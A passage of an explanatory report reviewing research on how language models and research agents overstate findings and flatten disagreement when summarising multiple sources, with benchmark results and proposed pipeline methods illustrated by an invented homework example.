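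One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg was better than placebo at improving blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, and had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group. It left out the doses, the 26 weeks, the comparison with placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

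Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalized conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries did, first with a plain request for a summary and then with an added instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
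| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader in every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose improvement of seven summaries could be chance. Peters and Chin-Yee tentatively compare this to people thinking of a pink elephant more when told not to, but they did not test the idea. A more ordinary possibility is that the models took "inaccuracies" to mean factual errors and did not connect the word with verb tenses. Either way, the result is a reason to ask for specific items, such as the number of participants and the duration, instead of accuracy in general.

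Temperature is a setting that controls how random an LLM's output is. At 0, where a model nearly always picks the most probable next word, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. Many chat interfaces do not let users change the temperature.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared several of the models with experts who write short summaries of medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the LLMs as for the experts, but the difference in frequency may be smaller. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had contained a generalized conclusion, the LLMs' rate would be about 55%, less than three times as high.

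The most serious objection to these figures is that some of the changes are harmless. One study found that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT-3.5 changed this to "does not significantly increase." Many doctors would accept the new wording. Peters and Chin-Yee grant that generalizations are often justified, but they measured departures from the original text without judging whether the evidence supported any particular one. That is the right standard for a record of claims, because the entry should contain what the authors wrote. Whoever combines the sources can decide later how far the result extends.

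The comparison between models is also less clear than it may look, because ChatGPT-4.5, with 41 generalized summaries, counted as significantly broader than the abstracts, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with 40, did not. The finding that the Claude models stayed close to the originals is well supported for Claude 2 but rather weakly supported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generalized twice as often as the abstracts did.

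*Generics in science communication* (2026) found that laypeople, scientists and two leading LLMs interpreted generic statements differently. It suggests that LLMs may widen claims in their summaries because they take generic statements in the original to cover more cases than the authors intended.

An AI tool that reads only a paper's abstract misses some of the hedges in the full text. Thelwall gave about 34,000 full articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model rated from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. Roughly 14,000 articles received all three ratings, and the results cover only those. In six of the eight journals, the discussion was rated lowest and either the abstract or the conclusions highest. The sections differed little in the social science and humanities journals,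 so an abstract on homework may omit fewer hedges than one in agronomy or chemistry.

Thelwall used one model and one publisher's journals, and no human readers rated the same sections. He argues that human ratings are unnecessary because the question is how an LLM would read the text. The result still supports a rule that the source field should note the section a passage comes from, and that whoever fills it in should look for the same result in the discussion before recording how firmly the authors state it.

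### Newer systems

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, tested more recent models for a related fault. They call a claim smoothed if it is a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and some of that evidence supports at least part of it, but it is stronger or broader than the evidence warrants. The systems they tested wrote full research reports, so the test covers more than note-taking. Some of the smoothing came from sources that disagreed with one another.

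Singha Roy and colleagues first use an LLM to extract the main conclusions from a report. For each conclusion, one agent searches the cited documents for passages that support it, and a second agent looks for passages that limit or contradict it. The program groups the passages by topic, and a judge then scores the conclusion from 1, for no smoothing, to 5. The researchers regard scores of 3 or more as materially misleading and scores of 4 or more as severe. The results below are for ResearcherBench, the largest of their four question sets, with 404 to 445 conclusions per system.

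| System | Score of 3 or more | Score of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27.4% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 28.9% | 3.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 51.5% | 3.6% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55.2% | 11.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 59.5% | 6.2% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 61.3% | 7.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93.4% | 35.3% |

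Overstated conclusions are therefore still common in 2026, though severe cases are rare in the GPT and Claude systems. The ranking of the models has changed since the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, who recommended Claude for summarising science. Here the two GPT models overstated about half as often as the Claude models. The tasks differ, so neither result refutes the other, but one test from a previous year is not enough to justify choosing a model for this work.

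The causes are uncertain. Gemini cited two to five times as many documents as the GPT models and wrote the longest reports, but within each system, reports with more citations were hardly more smoothed than others. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, and they conclude that working with the full documents can reduce smoothing. But Luna had one of the lowest smoothing rates, so unread pages cannot explain most of the difference between systems.

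One of their cases shows why a note-taker should read a document for its limits as well as its results. A report concluded that building images from discrete tokens, small units like the words of a text, looked more promising than the approach of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. It cited the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. In that paper, human judges preferred Emu3 to a version of Stable Diffusion, but Emu3 scored lower on GenEval, an automatic test. A note-taker looking only for support would record just the human judges' preference. The two searches that Singha Roy and colleagues use for checking would work just as well during note-taking. The note-taker would go through each document once for its claims and again for anything that limits them.

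### Entries for three homework sources

Three of the ten invented sources from the homework example show what such a record looks like. E is the news report with the minister, I is the study with the small sample, and J is the study that found a gain only for pupils over ten. The quotes and study details are also invented. J has two entries because it makes two claims of different kinds.

| Field | E | I | J, first claim | J, second claim |
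|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holder | The education minister | The authors of I | The authors of J | The authors of J |
| Source | News report, third paragraph | Study, discussion | Study, results | Study, discussion |
| Words in the source | "Homework raises results," the minister told reporters. | "We found no clear gain, but our sample is too small to rule one out." | "Pupils over ten with homework scored higher than those without. Younger pupils did not." | "Older pupils may find it easier to work alone." |
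| Kind | Opinion (no evidence given) | Finding | Finding | Interpretation |
| Scope | Not stated | 48 pupils in two primary schools, one term | 640 pupils aged 7 to 12 in one city, arithmetic tests, one school year | Pupils over ten |
| Hedges | None | "no clear gain", "too small to rule one out" | None | "may" |

The correct entry for the scope of E is "not stated". The parent asked about primary schools, but the minister did not mention an age group and may have been thinking of teenagers. The writer can see from this entry that the remark may not answer the parent's question.

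A short note such as "no gain" would be wrong for study I, because it leaves out the second half of the paper's sentence and would group the study with G and H as a source against homework.

The two entries for J separate a measured difference from a guess about its cause. If the notes merged them into "homework helps only pupils over ten, because they can work alone", the guess would seem as firm as the measurement. Recording that J tested arithmetic also prevents a report from extending the age limit to reading. If J's abstract said only that "homework benefits older pupils", a tool that had read nothing else would miss that the study covered arithmetic in a single city.

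An LLM that fills in these fields can make the same mistakes as one that writes a summary, and neither the EBU nor Peters and Chin-Yee tested this kind of record. Its main advantage is that it makes the mistakes easier to find. Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking one answer could take several hours, partly because missing or vague sources made the evidence hard to locate. With the original words beside each field, a checker can see within a minute that the minister's remark mentions no age group, or that the record dropped "may" from the second claim in J.

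## What models do when the sources disagree

Even if the search finds every position and the notes record each one correctly, the assistant still has to combine them. In the simplest design, an LLM receives all the documents at once and writes the synthesis in one go. Researchers have tested this by giving models documents that disagree and checking how much of the disagreement appears in the synthesis. Assistants often encounter such documents. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which 25% of unambiguous factual questions brought up contradictory search results.

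### Types of conflict

How a synthesis should handle a disagreement depends on why the sources differ. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) sorted 458 search queries into five types, based on how each query's results related to one another. Two annotators labelled each query independently and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the label. The researchers also defined how a good answer treats each type. The last column of the table applies the types to the homework question, with some new invented details.

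| Type | Queries | Example | What a good answer does | Homework version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | When did the Titanic set sail? | Answers directly | B and C report the same gain |
| Complementary information | 115 | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? | Combines the partial answers without presenting a debate | G tested only pupils under ten, so G and J can both be right |
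| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes? | Describes the debate neutrally | F finds a gain and H finds none in pupils of the same age |
| Outdated information | 62 | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? | Gives the latest figure and may mention older ones | A news article repeats a figure that the authors of A have since corrected |
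| Misinformation | 5 | When did season 5 of Prison Break come out? | Ignores the wrong source | A blog claims that J tested teenagers |

Leaving the corrected figure out of a homework report is good practice, but leaving out H hides an unresolved dispute. In both cases, the reader sees one confident statement with a valid citation.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, apply a different rule to conflicting research. Their test has 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts from PubMed. They call a conflict apparent if the study conditions explain it, and substantive if nothing in the abstracts does. In one substantive conflict, some rat studies report that the hormone ANP stimulates renin, an enzyme that helps regulate blood pressure, and others report that ANP inhibits it. Cattan and colleagues would want a neutral account of both results, whereas Zhang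 and colleagues want the answer to choose the better supported conclusion, here inhibition, and mention the opposing findings as limitations.

The same answer could therefore pass one test and fail the other. Each rule suits its own questions, because Zhang and colleagues kept only those for which their reviewers found one conclusion clearly better supported, whereas many in the other set, such as whether humans are fundamentally good or evil, have no such conclusion.

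### Faithful summaries with missing answers

Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023), in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, collected 245 news stories, mostly from March 2023, with ten articles on each. An LLM wrote questions that several of the articles answered differently, such as why some people welcomed a pause in AI development. It also extracted the answers, and human annotators checked them. Other people rated the models' summaries for coverage, the share of these answers that a summary included, and for faithfulness, the share of its sentences that the articles supported.

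GPT-4's summaries were 96% faithful but covered only 37% of the answers. A longer-context version of GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 98% and 36%. GPT-4 could not take in all ten articles, so the researchers first cut each one down to five sentences, which may have removed some answers. Many of the answers also differ without contradicting each other. For example, someone can welcome a pause both because bad actors could misuse AI and because AI needs regulation. The low coverage is therefore strong evidence that the summaries lose variety, but only indirect evidence about how models handle disputes.

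Some later models did better. In *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the same stories through newer systems and scored the summaries with an LLM judge. GPT-4o covered 55% of what the articles disagreed on or added to one another, Claude 3 Sonnet 48%, and Llama 3.1 70B only 24%. GPT-3.5 scored 33%, close to its score from the human raters, so the two sets of figures are roughly comparable.

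Liu and colleagues tested more recent, mostly small models on 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design. They gave each model documents from both sides and asked for a three-paragraph report. An LLM split each report into single claims and judged whether each document supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The share of claims with at least one supporting and one contradicting document was 51% for GPT-5.4 Mini, 53% for GPT-5.4 Nano and 54% for Qwen3-32B.

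The models mostly sided with the larger group of documents. Based on the averages that Liu and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 Mini, less than 30% of the documents that took a side on a typical contradicted claim opposed it. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute claims and note conflicts lowered the 51% by only one percentage point and raised Qwen3's figure by two.

These percentages don't measure how often models flatten disagreement. "Study F reports a gain, and study H reports none" counts as two contradicted claims, even though the reader needs both. Liu and colleagues suspect this is why the detailed instructions seemed to help so little. Their score also gives a conspiracy website the same weight as a reference work.

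### Whether summaries follow the balance of the evidence

A summary can mention both sides and still misstate which one has more support. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, tested this with film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, which publishes both a short summary of the critics' opinions and the percentage of reviews that were positive. A program estimated how positive each summary sounded. The correlation between these estimates and the percentage was 0.84 for the site's human-written summaries, 0.90 for GPT-4's, and between 0.44 and 0.79 for a range of older models.

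GPT-4 lost its advantage, and its correlation fell to 0.68, when the researchers changed the mix of reviews. For films with mixed reviews, they deleted the positive reviews in steps of 10% until none were left, then did the same with the negative ones. The tone of the models' summaries shifted less than the reviews did, and often changed only after a large change in the reviews.

DeYoung and colleagues ran a similar test on systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical trials. They removed trials until the combined result changed from a significant effect to none, or the reverse. GPT-4's summaries matched the new result 53% of the time, compared with 64% when it had all the trials. These figures are rough, because the program used to identify the summaries' conclusions was right about only 69% of the human-written ones.

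The nearest recent equivalent is *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026), which has 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Four agents built on open-weight models searched the medical literature and wrote answers. When they could find the Cochrane review itself, their mean scores were between 0.84 and 0.90 out of 1. For 40 of the questions, Gumus also tested the agents with the review and any research newer than the review's search date hidden. The agents then had to work from the trials, and their scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57.

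So the agents were good at repeating a synthesis that experts had already made but much weaker at making their own. The agents also had to find the trials, so some of the drop probably comes from searching rather than combining. Doubling the number of steps they could take changed the agents' ranking in this condition.

Even with the review available, 19% to 33% of the answers misstated the certainty of the evidence, and 78% of those overstated it. The benchmark's expected wording is, for example, "may" for low certainty and "probably" for moderate certainty. Gumus drafted the scoring rules alone, and physicians are still reviewing them. All four models ran on a laptop, so leading commercial systems may do better.

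### Whose speeches survive in a debate summary

Parliamentary debates are a good test of omission because the transcript records every speaker. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches.

They first had to replace the usual way of scoring summaries, which compares the meaning of the whole summary with that of the whole source. In their example debate, John wants to spend money on doughnuts, Paul calls this a waste, and Ringo prefers pastries. BERTScore, a standard metric, gave 0.72 to a summary that swapped John's and Paul's opinions and 0.71 to one that left Ringo out, but only 0.62 to a correct paraphrase.

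Their replacement gives another model the finished summary and a speaker's name, asks it to reconstruct what that person argued, and uses BERTScore to compare the reconstruction with the original speech. If the summary left the speaker out, the score is close to zero because there is nothing to reconstruct. With this method, the swapped summary fell to 0.50 and the one without Ringo to 0.51, both now below the paraphrase at 0.56. Three human annotators checked the reconstructions and judged them accurate 96% of the time.

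The table shows how a speaker's expected score depends on when they spoke, calculated from the regression coefficients that Cunningham and colleagues report. The scores look low partly because even the faithful summary of the doughnut debate scored only 0.77.

| Model | First speech | Middle of the debate | Last speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
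| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The two Claude models favoured early speakers, while the two small models favoured late ones and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 was the least affected by speaking order. Adding "give equal attention to all speakers" to the instructions had no significant effect on this pattern in any model, but summarising each speech separately beforehand reduced it.

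Speakers of languages with few Wikipedia articles, the researchers' proxy for scarce training data, also scored lower, even when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations. This result is less certain than the effect of speaking order because the translators often went through a third language, which may have lost detail, and the scoring program may be worse at these languages.

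The Claude models' summaries also included more of what left-of-centre groups had said than of what other groups had. This gap came from omission rather than misreporting. Phi-4 showed the same gap only after each speech had been summarized separately. Before that, it left out so many speakers that no difference between parties could be measured.

News summaries show a different political pattern. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) gave 13 open-weight models articles about the same event from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. The summaries gave too little room to the centre and too much to the left and right. As in Yang's audit, the political labels describe the outlet, not the article. Still, the result suggests that a correction for one political bias in one kind of text may not work for other kinds.

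### Resolving a conflict or hiding a dispute

Most of these tests can't distinguish an assistant that drops an outdated figure from one that drops a minority position. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a grading rule for "source blending", another name for flattening. Under that rule, differing numbers count as a conflict, so an answer that gave only the current number of countries with same-sex marriage would fail, though Cattan and colleagues would accept it. The coverage score of Huang, Laban and colleagues can't make the distinction either, because it counts every missing answer as a loss.

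The test by Cattan and colleagues can make the distinction because it labels conflicts by type. An LLM judge decided whether each response handled the conflict as its type requires, and agreed with human judgements on 89 of 100 examples. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, in its extended reasoning mode, handled conflicts as required.

| Type of conflict | Plain prompt | Prompt that states the type |
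|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2% | 87.9% |

With a plain prompt, the model resolved about three quarters of the conflicts that have a right answer but presented only about a third of the real disputes as disputes. In the failures that the researchers read, the model gave a single viewpoint on a dispute or leaned heavily towards one, and it often hedged or listed several possibilities when a question had one right answer. Checking the citations would not expose these failures, since the sources supported 96% of the model's factual sentences.

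Zhang and colleagues tested eight newer models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The stronger ones often scored above 85% when the abstracts agreed, when the question specified the conditions that explained a conflict, or when the abstracts didn't answer the question. On substantive conflicts, the models reached the reviewers' conclusion in only 4% to 34% of cases, even though the prompt named the type of conflict and told them to choose. Of the 5,376 failed answers the researchers analysed, 69% did not commit to a main conclusion.

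Such an answer reports the disagreement but gives equal weight to a strong trial and a weak one. The low scores probably overstate the problem, because the reviewers judged the strength of the evidence from abstracts alone. The stronger models more often failed by choosing a conclusion that the abstracts supported but that wasn't the one the reviewers preferred.

The models also underestimated how serious the conflicts were. They labelled 35% of substantive conflicts as apparent and 30% of apparent conflicts as no conflict. A research assistant that decides for itself how to treat a disagreement may therefore choose the wrong treatment before it starts writing.

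### Why positions disappear

One explanation is that models treat frequency as importance. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* argues that many summarisers favour majority views for this reason. In the news stories studied by Huang, Laban and colleagues, summaries did include an answer more often when more articles contained it. That can be reasonable, since a widely reported answer may deserve the space. It becomes a fault when the repetitions are not independent, as with B, C and D in the homework set, which all use one survey. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) requires any system that synthesises research to distinguish independent repetitions from dependent ones.

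In one example from Liu and colleagues, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum. After a program pointed out conflicts among its documents, the model changed its answer to say that chewing gum itself is illegal, because that claim appeared on several authoritative-looking pages.

Models do not always follow the answer with the most support. A single source that states an answer outright can outweigh several that support a different answer only through reasoning. In *DRNOISE* (2026), the right answer followed from two separate chains of records, but no document stated it directly. The researchers then added one plausible document that stated a wrong answer. Some research agents stopped at that document even after they had found the records.

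The evidence that a source's position in the input matters is more direct, because researchers can change the order and leave everything else the same. DeYoung and colleagues shuffled the same film reviews up to 100 times and got summaries with noticeably different tones. Padmakumar and colleagues found that GPT-4o covered the first articles best, while Llama 3.1 covered the last ones best.

Cunningham and colleagues kept the speeches in their real order, which makes their result harder to interpret. Rapporteurs and the main speakers for each party group usually open these debates, so some of the extra attention may be deserved. The speakers' importance can't explain the whole pattern, however, because different models favoured opposite ends of the same debates.

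Huang, Maab and Yamagishi found no significant effect of article order in their 13 models. They kept only events with under 5,000 words of text in total, which may be too short for much to get lost in the middle. They also scored the balance between political camps, and that balance can stay the same when a model neglects the middle articles, if each camp loses about equally.

It is much less clear how often a model's prior knowledge overrides the documents. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have remembered the published verdicts on the films, which would explain why it adjusted so little to the altered sets of reviews. They call this speculation, and add that removing strongly worded reviews may have made the task harder. Such failures can happen without memory. The documents in Xiao and Yu's search experiments described fictional worlds, and the order of the results still changed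 the models' answers.

The last explanation is that training rewards a single fluent answer. DeYoung and colleagues point out that the standard way to train a summariser rewards it for reproducing the words of a reference summary, without checking whether the result reflects the balance of the inputs. The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash fit this explanation, since it handled 88% of disputes properly once the prompt named them as disputes, which means it had the ability but did not use it by default.

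The refusals that Zhang and colleagues recorded are harder to explain if training rewarded only firm answers. Such training should have made the models choose too readily, but most of the failures came from not choosing at all. Developers may have trained models to be cautious on medical questions and direct on everyday ones. Neither team varied the training, so their results cannot test this explanation.

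## Keeping positions apart before the text is written

When an LLM combines sources and writes the prose in one pass, it leaves no record of which positions it kept, so nobody can check that decision. Several research teams instead record the positions first and combine or select them by a fixed rule, then have the model put the result into words. A rule can also lose a position, but people can read and test the rule.

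### Belief merging

*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, from January 2026, takes its rule from belief merging, a branch of logic about combining sets of statements that contradict each other. The researchers tested it on 914 films from Rotten Tomatoes, averaging 94 reviews per film and 21 words per review. According to an LLM classifier, about 40% of the films had critics with opposing views on at least one aspect.

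An LLM first reads each review and scores the critic's opinion of seven aspects: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. Scores range from 0 (the critic did not like the aspect) to 1 (the critic liked it), and aspects the critic did not mention stay blank.

A program then considers every possible verdict on the film. Seven aspects with two values each give 2⁷ = 128 verdicts. The distance between a verdict w and a critic c is

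d(w, c) = Σ |wⱼ − cⱼ|,

where the sum runs over the aspects j that the critic scored. If the verdict praises plot and script, and the critic liked the plot but not the script, the distance is 1. The program adds up the distances to all the critics and picks the verdict with the smallest total. If several verdicts tie, it averages them. Finally, an LLM turns each value into a short sentence, such as "The script lacks depth and coherence", and condenses the seven sentences into a paragraph. It never sees the reviews.

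The researchers write that this produces a compromise "rather than collapsing disagreement through majority voting". Their general formula doesn't specify how to combine the critics' distances, but their appendix uses a sum, which amounts to a majority vote. The program can find the best value for each aspect separately. Calling the plot good adds one point to the sum for every critic who disliked it, and calling it bad adds one point for every critic who liked it, so the majority's value always gives the smaller sum. When critics' scores fall between 0 and 1, the rule rounds their average.

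A film whose plot 48 critics praised and 46 panned therefore gets the same value for plot as one whose plot all 94 praised. The value would show the disagreement only if the critics were exactly tied, and even then the reader may not see it, because the prompt that turns values into sentences describes only 1 and 0.

### The rule applied to the homework sources

In the homework example, the result depends heavily on how the distances combine. On the single aspect "homework raises results", the careless reading puts A to F on one side and G, H and I on the other. The careful reading counts B, C and D as one survey and leaves out the minister's remark and the inconclusive study I. J is set aside for now because a yes-or-no value cannot record its age limit.

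| How the distances combine | Cost of "gain" | Cost of "no gain" | Merged result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, careless reading | 3 | 6 | Gain |
| Sum, careful reading | 2 | 3 | Gain |
| Largest single distance, either reading | 1 | 1 | Tie, so "mixed" |

If the positions are summed, the model that writes the report receives only "homework raises results". It cannot mention G and H, because nothing in its input refers to them. Reading the sources more carefully narrows the margin, but the input still omits G and H.

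The last row uses a worst-case rule, which scores each verdict by its distance from the furthest source. This preserves the disagreement here, but it would also return "mixed" if a single blog post contradicted a hundred studies, which is false balance. Neither rule's output shows how many sources are on each side or who they are.

J can be included if the question is split into two aspects, one for pupils under ten and one for pupils over ten. J then scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Suppose A, the survey and F score 1 on both, H scores 0 on both, and G, which tested only younger pupils, scores 0 on the first and has no score on the second. For younger pupils, the summed distance is 3 for both "gain" and "no gain", a tie. For older pupils, it is 1 for "gain" and 4 for "no gain". The same rule now gives a much better merged result, "mixed for younger pupils, a gain for older ones".

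The choice of aspects matters at least as much as the formula. The film researchers could fix their seven aspects in advance because reviewers mostly discuss the same things. For an unfamiliar question, someone has to notice which aspects matter, such as age, before the merging starts. If A reported only an average, scoring it as a gain for both age groups is a guess, since older pupils could account for all of the gain.

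### Belief merging results by model

For comparison, the researchers gave each model all the reviews in one prompt that asked for the full range of opinions. GPT-4.1 then scored the summaries out of 10 against the reviews. Coverage measures how many of the important opinions a summary includes, and contrast measures how clearly it expresses disagreement among the critics.

| Model | Coverage, one prompt | Coverage, belief merging | Contrast, one prompt | Contrast, belief merging |
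|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |

Belief merging helped the two Llama models greatly, made almost no difference to the Qwen models and lowered GPT-5's score for contrast. The Llama gains probably have little to do with flattening. For the one film whose summaries the researchers print in full, both Llama models answered the single prompt with code or instructions for writing a summary. Belief merging gave them the much easier task of joining seven short sentences.

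The majority vote's contrast scores of 5 to 7 are oddly high. The judge may have given credit for contrasts between aspects, such as strong acting and a weak plot, which the merged summaries do contain. The printed example is *The Words*, a drama about literary plagiarism. With the single prompt, GPT-5 reported that critics found the themes thin and that some praised the performances, particularly Jeremy Irons's. After belief merging, it wrote that the film's "themes are engaged with clarity" and gave no indication that any critic disagreed.

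The method also needs about 96 LLM calls for an average film instead of one, because a model has to score every review separately. The experiments took roughly 13 days on one graphics processor and cost about $600 in fees for GPT-5 and GPT-4.1.

### One speaker for each document

A system can also skip the vote and pass every position on to the writing stage. *MoDS* (Balepur, Siu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a format like a panel discussion, for yes-or-no questions on which the documents disagree, such as whether law school is worth it. Each document gets its own LLM, called a speaker, and another LLM acts as moderator.

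The system first finds the three passages in each document that are most relevant to the question, and an LLM uses them to plan a few topics. For each topic, the moderator chooses the relevant documents and writes a separate question for each one. Each chosen document's speaker then finds the three passages in the document that best match its question and lists the facts that support "yes" and those that support "no". Every fact goes into an outline under its topic, with its document number and its "yes" or "no" label. Another LLM call turns the outline into the summary, either all at once or one topic at a time.

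This format handles J better than a single yes-or-no value because a speaker can enter facts on both sides. J's speaker can write "yes: pupils over ten with homework scored higher" and "no: younger pupils did not". The format is less reliable at preserving who holds a view, because the outline has a field for the document but none for the person. In a printed outline on electric cars, one entry does name its holder, the investor Vinod Khosla, because the moderator's question asked for his view. On the homework question, E's speaker could easily write "yes: homework raises results" without naming the minister. The labels also need checking, since about one in five was wrong.

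Balepur and colleagues tested the system on 473 questions, each with about ten documents, and measured the share of documents that the summaries cited. Separately, 76 people rated the balance of a sample of summaries from 1 to 5. The table gives the results for DebateQFS, a set of 183 questions that Balepur's team built from a debate website. The citation figures are for summaries with three topics.

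| Method | Documents cited, whole summary | Documents cited, average paragraph | Balance, whole summary | Balance, paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All documents in one prompt | 59% | 28% | 3.55 | 2.78 |
| Summarise each document, then merge | 79% | 36% | 3.70 | 3.10 |
| MoDS, written topic by topic | 87% | 61% | 4.03 | 3.84 |

The largest gain is within paragraphs. A summary written from one prompt may present "yes" in one paragraph and "no" in another, whereas the outline puts both under each topic. Readers found the MoDS summaries about as easy to read as the others. On the other 290 questions, summarising each document separately was rated 3.94 for balance across whole summaries, close to the 4.04 for MoDS, so much of the benefit may come from reading the documents one at a time.

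The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. When a single prompt supplied the facts for all the documents, the outlines contained fewer than half as many facts. Replacing the outline with free-form paragraphs made the summaries less balanced. Removing the moderator, so that every document contributed to every topic, raised the share of documents cited on the 290 questions from 90% to 96% in whole summaries and from 61% to 75% in paragraphs. So the moderator mainly saves money, and a user who worries about omitted positions may prefer to do without it.

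With ten documents and three topics, the system needs up to 37 LLM calls: one to plan, three for the moderator, 30 for the speakers and three to write. Each call is fairly short because the speakers read only a few passages. The main experiments used a GPT-4 model from November 2023, so they don't show how large the gap would be with a current model.

One of the two automatic measures of balance gives its best score when a summary cites equal numbers of "yes" and "no" documents. That suits the questions Balepur and colleagues chose, since they excluded questions whose two answers are not equally valid, such as whether the earth is flat. On questions like those, the measure would reward false balance. The second measure compares the cited documents with the split in the whole collection, which is safer as long as the collection is sound.

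### Choosing key points that differ

Padmakumar and colleagues, who tested plain prompting on news stories (see the previous section), also built a method that selects content for variety. An LLM breaks each article into key points, each a single piece of information. A program then picks a varied subset, and the LLM rewrites it as a summary.

The selection uses a determinantal point process, a statistical model that gives a set a higher probability the less its items resemble each other. In the simplest version, a pair of key points with similarity s gets a weight of 1 − s². Two near-duplicates with a similarity of 0.9 get 0.19, and two unrelated points with a similarity of 0.2 get 0.96. The weight of a larger set is the determinant of the table of similarities between its points. The program does not need a target number of points, because a more varied collection yields a larger selection.

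The table shows what share of the test questions an LLM judge could answer correctly from the summaries.

| Model | One prompt | All key points | Key points chosen by an LLM | Key points chosen for variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 54% | 57% | 58% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 48% | 57% | 54% | 59% |
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 35% | 44% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24% | 35% | 34% | 37% |

GPT-4o gained only three points, compared with 11 to 14 for the other models. On a larger set of questions, with ten per article, it gained seven, from 48% to 55%. Longer summaries did not explain the gains, except perhaps for Claude, whose summaries varied in length between methods. Scores also depended on how the program calculated similarity. Across four variants, GPT-4o scored between 58% and 61% on the original questions and Claude between 52% and 63%.

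For ten articles, the method takes about 11 LLM calls, one to extract the key points from each article and one to write. It also covered the articles more evenly, reducing GPT-4o's bias toward the first articles and Llama's toward the last.

On the homework sources, the method would sensibly drop two of the three near-identical findings in B, C and D. But it could also drop one side of the main dispute, because "Homework raises results" and "Homework does not raise results" share most of their words, and a similarity measure may well treat them as near-duplicates. Padmakumar and colleagues did not test this, but they warn that the method ignores how reliable an article is. It may even favor baseless claims, because nothing else in the collection resembles them.

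### Marking contrasts in a graph

Vuong, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *A Training-Free Mixture-of-Agents Framework for Multi-Document Summarization*, look for disagreement directly. They use an LLM to build a knowledge graph from the documents, which is a network of entities, such as people and companies, and the relations between them. The LLM labels a relation "contrastive" if the text describes two entities disagreeing, reporting conflicting numbers or making opposing claims.

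An algorithm then divides the graph into communities, groups of entities with many links among them. Each community gets a summary of one or two sentences and a flag showing whether it contains a contrast. Another prompt tells the model to combine these summaries and acknowledge a conflict wherever the flag is set. A final step merges the resulting draft with two others, a selection of sentences from the documents and an ordinary LLM summary.

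The flag is a simple way to carry a warning from one stage to the next, but it contains only "true" or "false". If F and H end up in a flagged community, the model that combines the summaries gets a warning of a conflict, but it gets the details of who found what only if the short community summary includes them. A field that listed each side with its holder would fix this with little overhead.

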